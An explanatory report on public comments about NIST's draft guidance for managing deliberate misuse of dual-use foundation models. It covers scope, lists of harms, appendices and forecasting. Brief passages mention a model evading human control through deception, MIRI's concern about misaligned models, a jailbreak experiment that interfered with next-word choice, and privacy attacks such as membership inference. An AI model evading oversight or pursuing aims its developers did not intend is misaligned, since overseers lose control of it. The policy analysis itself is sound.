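# Public comments on NIST's draft guidance for managing misuse of dual-use foundation models (NIST AI 800-1)

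## What the draft guidance asked and how the comments were taken

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) is a draft set of guidelines for companies that build powerful general-purpose AI models. It deals only with deliberate misuse, such as using a model to develop a biological weapon or attack computer networks. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the U.S. government's agency for measurement and technical standards, and the document is number 800-1 in NIST's series on AI. The institute released the first draft on 26 July 2024, rewrote it after a round of public comment, and released the second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), on 15 January 2025.

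Nobody has to follow the guidance. NIST is not a regulator, and at the launch it described the contents as "voluntary best practices". It added the word "voluntary" to the opening sentence in the second draft. Some commenters had read the first draft as more than advice. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI development, wrote that one recommendation on safeguards "mandates" action by developers, although NIST had offered its practices only as examples of how to meet its objectives.

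The project began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes NIST, to establish guidelines to help AI developers test their models, including guidelines on assessing and managing the safety of dual-use foundation models. According to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the first draft was one of five products the department announced on the order's 270th day. By the time of the second draft, the institute could also cite a National Security Memorandum of 24 October 2024, which directly assigned it the task of issuing such guidance.

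### The terms

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that can be applied to many different tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Executive Order 14110 also requires it to have at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Under the order, a foundation model is dual-use if it performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful automated cyber attacks, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added protections against these uses. Commenters disputed both the size threshold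 and the list of dangers.

A model's parameters are also called its weights, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through a website or an API, a connection through which other software sends requests and receives answers. Or it can publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight, meaning anyone may download, run and modify it, including by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data). A developer that runs the model itself can limit misuse by watching for suspicious requests, cutting off users or withdrawing the model. Once the weights are public, it can do very little of this because it doesn't control the copies.

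A safeguard is a measure that prevents, detects or blocks misuse. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's examples, in an appendix to the first draft, include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, teaching the model to refuse harmful requests, running separate software that flags and blocks such requests, and opening access to a small audience first. The institute also counted withholding the model's weights and stopping development as safeguards. A developer can test its safeguards with a red team, a group of testers who act as attackers and try to get around them.

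Misuse risk, the guidance's central term, is the risk that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm, measured by how likely the harm is and how large it would be. The institute included harms that were already happening, such as the generation of child sexual abuse material and of intimate images of real people without their consent. It left out accidents, bias, discrimination and models' tendency to state falsehoods, and pointed developers to other government guidance on those subjects.

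### Seven objectives

The U.S. AI Safety Institute built the first draft around seven objectives. It kept all seven in the second draft and retitled them.

| First draft | What the institute asked of developers | Title in the second draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Anticipate potential misuse risk | List who might misuse the model and how, judge the harm, and forecast the model's capabilities before building it | Identify potential misuse risk |
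| 2. Establish plans for managing misuse risk | Decide what level of risk is unacceptable, and plan the security and safeguards to stay below it | Plan to manage misuse risk |
| 3. Manage the risks of model theft | Stop outsiders and insiders from stealing the weights, and hold back development until security is good enough | Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary) |
| 4. Measure misuse risk | Test for dangerous capabilities, and have red teams attack the safeguards | Measure misuse risk associated with model deployments |
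| 5. Ensure that misuse risk is managed before deploying foundation models | Widen access to the model only when the remaining risk is within the organisation's own limit | Mitigate misuse risk before deployments |
| 6. Collect and respond to information about misuse after deployment | Monitor for misuse, prepare for incidents, and protect employees and outside researchers who report problems | Monitor and respond to misuse |
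| 7. Provide appropriate transparency about misuse risk | Publish regular reports, disclose risk management to people able to hold the developer to account, and report incidents | Disclose misuse risk management practices |

Under Objective 2, each developer, rather than the institute, sets the limit on acceptable risk, and may weigh the model's expected benefits in doing so. The other objectives refer back to that limit. The developer compares the risk it predicts from theft with the limit before building a more capable model, and checks the risk against the limit again before release, using test results. A developer that tolerates high risk could therefore follow every step and still release a model that a more cautious company would withhold.

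The institute also admitted that nobody yet knew how to do much of this well, and it listed seven difficulties before the objectives. For example, good performance on one task may be weak evidence of performance on a related one, and there were few effective ways to check whether safeguards hold up under real conditions. Commenters used this admission to criticize the draft. The AI Alliance complained that one section described solutions as missing and the next recommended that developers apply them.

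### How a practice works

Each objective is an outcome to aim for, and the practices under it are suggested ways to reach it. The first draft has 21 practices. Each comes with recommendations for carrying it out effectively and a list of documentation, meaning records a developer could show to the public or to selected outsiders as evidence that it did what it said. A developer may substitute its own practice if it documents the substitute equally well and explains why it works at least as well as the original.

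Practice 1.1, the first under Objective 1, is to keep a list of threat profiles that covers the significant ways in which malicious actors might misuse the model. It has three recommendations:

1. Specify, for each profile, the capabilities that cause concern, the actor who might exploit them and the malicious task that the actor might accomplish.
2. Consider the misuse risks that are already known, such as weapons development, cyber attacks and sexual abuse imagery.
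3. Consider consulting outside experts about gaps in the list, perhaps by letting them experiment freely with the model.

The practice calls for developers to "specify" the parts of each profile but only to "consider" bringing in experts. The institute suggested that developers document the list of profiles, explain how they chose the profiles and judged the coverage sufficient, and describe the role of any experts.

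Suppose a developer plans a model that will be good at finding flaws in software. One of the developer's threat profiles might pair that capability with a moderately skilled extortion gang trying to break into hospital networks. Under Practice 1.2, the developer then estimates how much harm the gang could do if it succeeded, how often such gangs would try, and how far the model would increase the scale of the attacks, lower their cost or make them more effective, compared with the tools the gang already has. The developer also considers whether some defence outside the model would stop the attack no matter how cheap the model made it.

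The developer then uses the profile in later steps of the guidance. It sets a risk threshold for the profile under Practice 2.1 and tests the model's ability to find software flaws under Practice 4.1. Under Practice 4.2, a red team tries to do what the gang would do, allowing for any difference in time, money and expertise between the testers and the gang. Under Practice 5.3, the developer considers the results when deciding whether to release the model. The first step matters a great deal because a danger that isn't listed there gets no threshold or test of its own.

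### Two rounds of comment

The first comment period ran from 26 July to 9 September 2024 under docket NIST-2024-0002 on regulations.gov, the federal government's website for public comments. The second ran from 15 January to 15 March 2025 under docket NIST-2025-0001. The Federal Register's *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* (2025) sets out the terms of the second round. People could comment by email, through the website or by post, and every submission became part of the public record. The institute did not accept comments submitted with a request for confidentiality, so a company with private evidence of how its safeguards fail could not have submitted it without making it public.

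NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which announced the second draft, reports that more than 70 experts from industry, academia and civil society responded to the first. Many of the organisations that commented also published their letters, which fall into rough groups.

Trade bodies wrote on behalf of business. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) has nearly 400 member companies, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) described itself as a long-standing supporter of NIST's work on AI. In its summary of its letter, SIIA asked NIST to give technical guidance where it exists and to label a practice "aspirational" where it does not. SIIA also objected that NIST had treated all dual-use models alike.

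The AI Alliance, representing the open-source side, wrote one of the most detailed letters. It asked the institute to involve companies other than the initial developer, judge a model by the risk it adds to what already exists, give more weight to benefits, and avoid recommendations that only a closed model's owner could follow. Free-market and pro-innovation think tanks agreed with some of this. Jung (2024), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, started from the method of weighing only the added risks and benefits, which another Commerce agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, had used for open models. But an organisation's general outlook did not fully predict its requests. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for more guidance in places, including a mechanism for reporting incidents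 and attention to networks of AI agents through which misuse could spread.

Two civil-liberties groups commented, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), which did so in both rounds. In its second letter, CDT (2025) welcomed the institute's clearer statement of the guidance's narrow scope and noted that the guidance would not help developers prevent bias or unlawful discrimination. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (Princeton CITP, 2024) also sent a letter, in which they commended the institute for taking up the problem.

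The AI-safety organisations, which work on severe risks from advanced AI, tended to want more from the institute. In its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) acknowledged the focus on malicious people but saw a need for later guidance on accidents and on misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), in its *Response to the RFC* (request for comments), wanted the objectives rearranged to follow a model's life, from the assessment before training to the analysis after an incident. The Center for AI Policy belongs in this group, as do Schuett, Williams and colleagues, who wrote *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford.

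A few commenters fit none of these groups. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, sent a letter on the first draft. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) was a comment in the second round. The Federation of American Scientists, which promotes the use of science in public policy, published its views in *Public Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute’s Draft Document*.

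An association's comments are an imperfect guide to what any one AI company wanted, because a body with hundreds of members has to write something all of them can accept. The AI Alliance stated that its letter was not meant to reflect the views of any particular member.

### What NIST said it changed

NIST named five changes in the second draft:

1. A new appendix describes existing approaches to measuring misuse risk.
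2. Two more appendices apply the guidelines to particular dangers, one to chemical and biological misuse and the other to cyber misuse.
3. The institute put more stress on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools.
4. It revised the guidelines so that developers of open models could apply them in proportion to the risk.
5. It added material for other actors in the supply chain, from cloud companies to app stores.

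The third change was partly one of emphasis. Practice 1.2 included the comparison with tools the attacker already has from the start, but in the second draft the U.S. AI Safety Institute made marginal risk part of the statement of scope. Most of the new material is at the back of the document. The objectives and practices grew from 14 pages to 16, while the chemical and biological appendix alone takes up another 16. Some changes are not on NIST's list. The Institute added "if necessary" to the title of the objective on theft and acknowledged in a new footnote that some objectives may not be fully achievable given the state of the science.

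NIST did not attribute any change to a particular letter in its announcement, so links between comments and changes have to be inferred by comparing the letters with the two drafts. A match between a letter and the new text makes influence likely but does not show whose it was. Some commenters have nevertheless credited their own letters. The AI Alliance says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. This is plausible, since three of the five announced changes (on marginal risk, open models and other actors) answer requests in its letter, but Jung had also argued from marginal risk. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) describes the added detail on timing across a model's life as a response to the group's earlier feedback, but IAPS had asked for something very similar. The National Security Memorandum may also have prompted some changes, particularly the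 new appendices, because it assigned the institute to produce guidance on testing and several specific topics between the two drafts.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the main legal basis for the second draft, on 20 January 2025, five days after the draft was released. Commenters continued to send letters until March. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, where "super intelligence" covers commercial AI in general. In early December 2026, NIST's list of the center's publications and news still showed the second draft and no final version.

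## Which models and which harms are covered

The guidance covers only deliberate misuse of dual-use foundation models. The U.S. AI Safety Institute took its definition of these models from Executive Order 14110 but wrote its own list of harms, and the two don't match well. The definition leaves out specialised models that people can use to cause some of the listed harms, such as sexual imagery of real people and new biological weapons.

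### The definition of a covered model

In both drafts, the U.S. AI Safety Institute quoted the order's definition in full. Under that definition, a dual-use foundation model is large, is trained on broad data, has a wide range of uses, and performs dangerous tasks at a high level or could easily be modified to do so. According to the order, training generally uses self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting missing parts of the data, such as the next word, without labels written by people.

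A developer knows how large its model is and how it was trained. Deciding whether a model is broad enough takes some judgment, but a chatbot clearly is, unlike a model that only forecasts the weather. The test of dangerous performance is much harder to apply. The order doesn't set a score that counts as a high level of performance, or a limit on how much work an "easy" modification may take. It introduces its examples of dangerous tasks with "such as", so a model could also qualify because of a danger the order doesn't mention.

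The scope is also circular, because a developer needs to know what a model can do before it can tell whether the guidance applies, but finding that out is most of the work under Objectives 1 and 4. Objective 1 starts before the model exists, when the developer has only a forecast of its capabilities. A developer could follow the early steps for every large general-purpose model and stop if it finds nothing dangerous, but the institute did not explicitly say this.

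Schuett, Williams and colleagues tried to count the models involved, using data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models. They estimated in September 2024 that developers had publicly released at least 180 models with self-supervised training and tens of billions of parameters. About 120 remained after they excluded models with narrow uses. They thought that few of these, if any, posed serious risks at the time.

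So whether the guidance covers a model depends almost entirely on the test of dangerous performance. The guidance covered more than a hundred models in 2024 or almost none, depending on how strictly a reader applied that test. Schuett and colleagues worried that companies would be too cautious and spend effort on harmless models. But a company that feels sure its model is harmless could just as easily conclude that the guidance doesn't apply and never run the tests that might show otherwise.

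A smaller problem was that the first draft used "foundation model" in two senses. The main text used it as shorthand for a dual-use foundation model, but the glossary defined it more broadly, without the criterion of dangerous performance. Anyone who relied on the glossary would have applied the guidance to every large general-purpose model. In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute merged the two glossary entries and left the definition of a dual-use model unchanged.

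### Proposals for a clearer boundary

Schuett and colleagues proposed that NIST name some models that are probably covered and some that probably aren't, and leave the rest open because nobody knows for certain which models pose serious risks. They thought NIST was the best-placed body in the executive branch to do this, though they expected the work to take several versions of the guidance.

Their main example of an inclusion was any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning individual calculations. The executive order already used this figure to decide which developers had to notify the Commerce Department about their models. It is a far higher bar than the order's test of size. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. For a model with 30 billion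 parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data, the sum is:

6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a fiftieth of the proposed figure, although the model easily has enough parameters to meet the order's definition.

With such a threshold, a developer can know that it is covered before training starts, because it can calculate the planned computation without measuring what the model can do. But computation is only a rough guide to capability, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledged, so they suggested that NIST might later add any model that exceeds set levels of misuse-relevant capability. That would be a better test of danger, but people would first have to agree on the levels. Schuett and colleagues gave image-only models as an example of an exclusion, because they did not think these were applicable across a wide range of contexts.

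SIIA (2024) objected to the same definition for a different reason. It wrote that the draft "presumes a degree of uniformity" among dual-use models, when differences between them affect whether a developer can foresee misuse at all. It gave the most space to openness, describing several kinds of access between fully closed and fully open models, such as using or fine-tuning the model through an API, downloading the weights and seeing the training data. It also listed differences in architecture, training method, applications, software libraries and computing needs, and asked for practices tailored to different types of model.

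SIIA's argument is persuasive for openness, because the publisher of an open model can do little about misuse. SIIA did not explain how the other features change the risk. It is hard to see why two models with the same abilities and the same kind of access would need different precautions because their developers used different software libraries. Two of the architectures it named, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, are best known for image generation, and models of that kind would rarely meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model. The Center for Data Innovation asked the institute to sort risks instead of models, separating predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, such as those of chatbots.

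The U.S. AI Safety Institute did not name the inclusions or exclusions that Schuett and colleagues wanted. It told organisations to meet the objectives in a way they "deem appropriate and proportionate" to the risks of their models, and it accepted that the work may vary with a developer's size and resources. This helps a company that isn't sure whether its model is covered, because assuming that it is covered now means less work, but it still leaves each company to decide whether the guidance applies.

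### Specialised biological models

Biological design tools are models that work with material such as protein or gene sequences and can propose new ones. Schuett and colleagues thought some of them had serious potential for misuse but didn't fit the order's definition, and asked NIST to state that at least parts of the guidance might suit them. Such models can fall outside the definition because their uses are narrow, not only because of their size. Schuett and colleagues excluded about 60 of the 180 models in their count for narrow use, giving models trained only on biological sequences as an example.

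The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on preventing pandemics and biological attacks, argued the point more strongly in its comment on the second draft, *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). It asked NIST to extend the guidance to the largest biological models and argued that these already meet the definition. That reading is questionable because the definition requires a wide range of contexts, which these models satisfy only if many different tasks within biology count as many contexts.

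The argument about risk from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security is better. In Appendix D, the new appendix on chemical and biological misuse, the U.S. AI Safety Institute warned repeatedly about novel agents and new abilities in biological design. The center pointed out that specialised models are the most likely source of both. It said these models increase the maximum possible harm, for instance by helping to design viruses that spread more easily or cause worse disease. The institute excluded them from the guidance in a footnote to the same appendix, but said they need further consideration.

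Appendix D does cover the case in which a general model operates a specialised one. The U.S. AI Safety Institute listed guiding a person through the use of biological tools and running such tools directly among the abilities that a developer might test. Specialised models are often hard for non-experts to use, so a chatbot that could run one for a novice might give many more people access to the specialised model's abilities. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted NIST to put much more emphasis on testing for this.

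NIST had also started separate work on these models, with an October 2024 request for information about the safety of chemical and biological AI. Separate guidance makes sense because many of the draft's practices assume a general-purpose generative model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests, for example, makes little sense if the model takes in only protein sequences. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security accepted that some practices might not apply to these models. It asked NIST to mark which ones do, and to refer readers to the separate guidance once it existed.

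### The list of harms

The U.S. AI Safety Institute named four kinds of misuse in the introduction to the first draft: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; deception and obfuscation; and sexual imagery (child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery). The main text excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination (false statements presented as fact), and an endnote excluded accidents. Commenters' objections to these exclusions mostly concern the word "deliberately" in the glossary's definition of misuse risk.

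The harms involving weapons, cyberattacks and deception come from the order's definition of a dual-use model, and the institute added sexual imagery. A developer whose model is covered because it is good at hacking should therefore also consider whether people could use it to make such images.

The order and the draft describe deception differently. The order's definition mentions a model "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight", which covers a model that escapes its overseers by itself. In the draft, the institute wrote of a model that aids deception, which suggests a person using it to deceive others. A model might therefore count as dual-use because it can evade control, but the guidance doesn't cover a model that does so without a malicious user.

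### Bias and privacy as routes to misuse

EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024) rejected the exclusion of bias and hallucination. EPIC argued that these "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from the way a technology and the people around it affect each other, are themselves misuse risks. It gave three reasons:

1. Attackers can exploit a model's biases to reconstruct its parameters or parts of its training data.
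2. Attackers can plant biases in a model on purpose. EPIC's example was an attack on models used in financial services that changes how businesses and consumers behave and so destabilises markets.
3. Bias can distort the results of tests and red-team exercises, so that a developer misses a danger or sees one that isn't there.

Not all of these reasons fit the institute's definition of misuse equally well. Planting a bias is deliberate, and a market crash would harm economic security. Planting a bias is closer to sabotaging a model than to using one, but the definition is loose enough to include it. Reconstructing a model is also deliberate, but it is a form of theft and would belong under Objective 3. Distorted test results are a reason to test well, which the institute already wanted, but they are not misuse. EPIC therefore showed that bias can be a means of misuse, which is less than it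 claimed. If a company's hiring software turns down qualified women and nobody intended it to, nobody has misused the software, so the guidance doesn't cover the case.

EPIC also objected to what it called a light-touch approach to privacy. The institute had noted that some safeguards may reduce users' privacy, and EPIC replied that poor privacy makes misuse more likely. Models can memorise personal details from their training data, and attackers can extract them. In a membership inference attack, an attacker uses a model's outputs to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. In an attribute inference attack, an attacker combines the outputs with a few harmless facts they already know about a person to deduce a sensitive one.

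One defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can pick out an individual's data. EPIC said the protection is limited and depends on where the noise is added. Noise in the training data works better against attribute inference than against membership inference. Noise in the loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) or in the gradients (the adjustments that reduce it) works better against membership inference. Adding noise to the weights may protect against both attacks, but it makes the model much less accurate.

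Extracting personal data is the clearest case of misuse in EPIC's letter, because a person deliberately uses the model to harm someone. Whether the harm is large enough to concern public safety depends on whose data the attacker gets and how much. EPIC asked the U.S. AI Safety Institute to add data breaches and planted biases to the known risks under Practice 1.1, and to have red teams look for privacy weaknesses. In the second draft, the institute did not include breaches or planted biases in its examples for threat profiles, and it kept the remark about trade-offs with privacy.

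In a joint letter of September 2024, CDT and Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of data and automation, argued more directly that people can use a model to discriminate on purpose. Someone might fine-tune a model to produce propaganda against a minority, or jailbreak it (get around its safeguards). The letter cited an experiment in which researchers interfered with how a model chooses its next word and got it to respond to a request for a video game that rewards violence against minority groups. The two groups also expected malicious actors to use foundation models much as Russia used social media to deepen social divisions before the 2016 U.S. election.

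These cases clearly meet the test of intent. The guidance is about public safety, but a lack of severity can't fully explain why the first draft seemed to exclude them, because the institute had already included intimate imagery, which mostly harms one person at a time. A kinder reading is that the institute meant to exclude only the biases and errors a model shows by itself, and that developers could always write a threat profile for deliberate discrimination. If so, the institute should have stated this, because a list of excluded subjects gives the opposite impression. CDT and Data & Society feared that developers would conclude that misuse against marginalised groups mattered less.

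Their other argument was that developers can't manage the listed harms while ignoring bias. Intimate imagery disproportionately targets women and LGBTQ+ people, and different age groups fall for different phishing scams. Safeguards can also be biased. CDT and Data & Society cited research in which automated filters for training data removed images of LGBTQ+ people more often than other images, and warned that tools for detecting abusive imagery might also work less well for LGBTQ+ people. They also gave an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online are non-consensual intimate depictions, though that figure doesn't show who the victims are.

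This second argument doesn't depend on counting bias as a kind of misuse. A developer that wants to know whether its filter stops abusive images has to check whether the filter works for everyone who might appear in them. The institute could have added that advice under Objective 4 without widening the guidance's scope.

### Accidents and misalignment

MIRI asked for later guidance on accidents and misalignment but did not dispute the definition of misuse. Neither is deliberate misuse, so neither fits the method NIST built on that idea. A threat profile starts from an actor with a harmful purpose, and there is no such person to describe when a model pursues an aim its developers never intended.

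Much of the rest of MIRI's letter would apply whether the danger comes from a person or from the model itself. MIRI warned that tests of AI models could create a false sense of security, because researchers understand so little about how the models work, and it argued that uncertainty often calls for greater caution. It wanted developers to record how well they had predicted their models' capabilities, test whether safeguards are adequate, and have a procedure for quickly withdrawing a model that turns out to be unacceptably dangerous.

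In a footnote to the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute repeated that the document does not cover accidental harms to public safety. In Appendix D, however, it suggested that organisations may also consider unintentional harm from researchers who lack safety expertise or oversight. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security welcomed the suggestion and wanted it to be more prominent. The center expected well-meaning people to cause a significant share of the harm, for example when a model gives instructions for making a supposedly harmless substance that turns out to be toxic.

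The center based this expectation on the history of risky laboratory research and on its view that far more people use these models for good purposes than for bad ones. That is plausible, but it is an assumption. The center's phrase for such cases, "accidental misuse", also contradicts the institute's definition, under which misuse is always deliberate. If NIST wants developers to assess such cases, it would do better to change the footnote than to leave one sentence in an appendix that contradicts it.

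The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security warned that the guidance itself could create a further danger. A developer whose red team appears to have obtained dangerous biological instructions from a model may feel pressure to test whether they work. That could lead to more hazardous laboratory experiments and to written protocols that someone could steal. The center wanted NIST to recommend explicitly that developers not run such tests on dangerous pathogens. NIST had noted only that organisations typically find safer substitutes valuable.

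### What the second draft changed

The U.S. AI Safety Institute changed the wording on harms in its revised draft. The introduction now describes misuse as deliberate harm "to public safety or national security", where the first draft had only "harm". The Institute dropped deception from the introduction's list, although evading human control is still part of the definition of a covered model. It also replaced the named exclusions of bias, discrimination and hallucination with a statement that the document does not address all important risks from foundation models.

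The table compares where each harm appears in the two drafts. "Examples" are the known risks that the institute suggested developers consider when writing threat profiles.

| Harm | First draft: introduction | First draft: examples | Second draft: introduction | Second draft: examples | Own appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (D) |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
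| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (E) |
| Deception and obfuscation | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Dropping deception from the introduction made little practical difference, because it was already missing from the first draft's examples. The change matters more for sexual imagery, which is still in scope. Developers who write their threat profiles from the examples will no longer see it there, so they may never test for it.

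A less noticed change went in the other direction. The first draft's introduction listed sexual imagery as a separate item. In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute made it an example of "harmful or dangerous content", a broader category that could also include material such as incitement to violence against a minority. This partly addresses the deliberate cases that CDT and Data & Society described, but the institute added no advice on handling them.

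CDT commented alone in March 2025 and largely dropped its earlier objection. Six months before, it and Data & Society had written that leaving out these kinds of misuse would be "a significant failure". CDT now recognised that one document can't practically cover every type of risk, on the condition that developers keep managing the excluded risks with the help of NIST's other guidance. It thanked NIST for stating the scope more clearly, although the second draft names fewer exclusions than the first. It also said that many of the practices, such as anticipating harms, testing before release and monitoring afterwards, are useful against more than deliberate misuse.

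### The choice of subjects for the appendices

Appendices D and E are the clearest sign of NIST's priorities. NIST said in January 2025 that it had added them to help apply the guidelines in "high-priority public safety and national security domains". When it announced the first draft in July 2024, NIST listed sexual imagery, along with biological weapons and cyberattacks, among the harms that the practices could help prevent. It did not mention sexual imagery in the January 2025 announcement.

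Appendix D now gives developers substantial guidance on the risk of biological weapons. In it, the U.S. AI Safety Institute described kinds of attackers and the barriers they face, and left some of the threat assessment to government agencies. It also sorted seven groups of abilities by how much legitimate use they have. Summarising scientific literature has many good uses and some potential for harm. Help with laboratory work has important uses but could also do serious damage. Spreading a biological agent over a large area has almost no legitimate use. The institute matched protections to these levels, from basic identity checks for the first to highly restricted access for the last.

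The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked NIST to add a warning about extinct pathogens, such as smallpox and old strains of influenza, because people today have no natural immunity to them and treatments may not be ready. It noted that information on these pathogens already exists, so an attacker might need only a general chatbot, not a specialised design tool. Such a chatbot falls within the guidance's definition of a covered model.

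Appendix E does the same for cyber misuse. In it, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recognised that cyber attackers are so numerous and varied that a developer often can't predict what each would do, but also can't ignore their differences.

The guidance addresses sexual imagery in a few lines elsewhere. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested filtering known abusive images out of training data. To test, without producing any child sexual abuse material, whether a model could make it, the institute suggested measuring how well the model makes explicit videos of adults and treating the result as partial evidence. NIST did not explain why this harm got no appendix. The most likely reason is a focus on national security, since the October 2024 memorandum that assigned the institute this work was a national security document. The institute can't have chosen appendix topics by how often the harms occur,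 because it classed sexual imagery as a current harm and AI-assisted biological weapons as a potential future one.

### Image models below the size limit

Even a long appendix on sexual imagery would not have covered many of the models that produce it, because they fall outside the guidance's definition. The original version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open-weight image generator, has roughly one billion parameters, far below the tens of billions in the definition. A model that generates only images may also be too narrow to meet the definition, and the exclusion that Schuett and colleagues proposed would have clearly ruled it out. The guidance does cover large general-purpose models that can also produce images.

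In an endnote to the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledged that people can also misuse many smaller, specialised models, "such as some generative image models". In the second draft, it kept this point but deleted the example. It also wrote that those responsible for such models should manage the risks, and that relevant parts of the guidelines may help. A small company that makes image models could therefore use the advice on filtering training data, but none of the document is addressed to such companies.

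Biological design tools raise the same problem. In both cases NIST listed a harm because it is severe, then limited the guidance to large, general models, although a small or narrow model can be enough to cause it. NIST could fix this by letting the definition vary with the harm, so that for sexual imagery the guidance would cover any model able to produce realistic images of people, whatever its size. That would bring in many small developers, for whom several commenters thought the guidance was already too burdensome.

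## Whether developers can anticipate misuse

A developer has to decide how to protect a model, and whether to build it at all, before anyone can test what it can do. Objective 1 deals with this problem. In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asked developers to estimate a model's capabilities before developing it and, from that estimate, assess how malicious people could misuse the model if they got hold of it. Many commenters doubted that anyone could do this well, and much of their evidence was already in the institute's own list of difficulties.

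### Three steps and seven difficulties

The first two practices under Objective 1 were to list threat profiles and to assess the impact of each. In Practice 1.3, the U.S. AI Safety Institute told developers to forecast a planned model's dangerous capabilities by finding similar models whose capabilities had already been measured, comparing their characteristics with those of the planned model, and estimating how the planned model would perform. Developers would then judge how uncertain the estimate was, based on how much the models differed, how the differences were likely to affect their capabilities, and how reliable and complete the tests of the older models were. If the forecast was uncertain and serious risk was possible, the institute suggested relying on it less, for instance by measuring the model's capabilities periodically during development.

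The order of these steps was awkward because a developer can't estimate how much the model would help an attacker, under Practice 1.2, until it has made the forecast in Practice 1.3. The institute described risk management as iterative, so a developer could redo the earlier steps, but starting with the forecast would have been simpler.

Problems that the institute described a few pages earlier also complicate each step. The table lists the seven difficulties it identified and how each affects anticipating misuse.

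| Difficulty in the first draft | Effect on anticipating misuse |
|---|---|
| Foundation models have uses in many fields | The list of threat profiles may miss some dangers |
| Performance on one task may not carry over to another | Test results from older models may mislead |
| The effect of more data, computing power or parameters is hard to predict | The forecast for a planned model is imprecise |
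| The link between a capability and real harm is often unclear | Estimates of impact may be far too high or too low |
| Methods for evaluating safeguards are new | A developer can't tell how much risk its safeguards will remove |
| Expertise on some dangers is scarce and information closely guarded | A developer may not know what an attack would require |
| Attackers are hard to imitate | A developer may misjudge what they could get out of a model |

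Some of these difficulties can lead developers to overestimate the danger. The institute noted that a cheap early test may suggest a dangerous capability that more realistic tests don't confirm. An attacker may also need physical equipment or a way to distribute a weapon, and controls on dangerous materials may affect the risk more than the model does.

### Too many uses to foresee

The AI Alliance argued that a developer can't feasibly anticipate every use of a general-purpose model. Its example was text summarisation. Summarising a restaurant's lunch options and summarising potential threats from a terrorist organisation are the same technical task, but they carry different risks. The company that builds an application knows its purpose, but the developer of the underlying model may not.

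This example is about the risk of error, while the guidance is about deliberate misuse. Someone who asks for a summary of terrorist threats is probably an intelligence analyst or a police officer, and the danger is that the model leaves out something important. A model that writes persuasive emails would have been a better example, since a charity and a fraudster might ask it for much the same thing.

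The U.S. AI Safety Institute asked for threat profiles that cover "significant ways" in which people might misuse the model, not a list of every use. A developer can therefore start from the harms and work backwards. A chatbot has countless uses, but there are far fewer ways to kill thousands of people or shut down a power grid, and specialists have studied many of them for decades. Working backwards does not help with kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of. To partly address this, the institute suggested letting outside experts experiment freely with the model.

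The AI Alliance accepted most of this elsewhere in its letter. It wrote that developers of open models find it challenging to anticipate all potential misuses, but "can and should identify the most significant ones". It asked NIST to name the areas they should focus on. The first draft already named several, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. The AI Alliance's stronger complaint was that NIST gave no guidance on how to develop threat profiles or prioritize them. The institute later provided such guidance for chemical, biological and cyber misuse in Appendices D and E.

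### Methods that do not exist yet

A developer might know which dangers to look for but have no reliable way to estimate them. The AI Alliance wanted NIST to recommend research into methods for doing so instead of practices that relied on those methods. It pointed out that a model learns its behaviour from data, so no program code defines how an application turns inputs into outputs.

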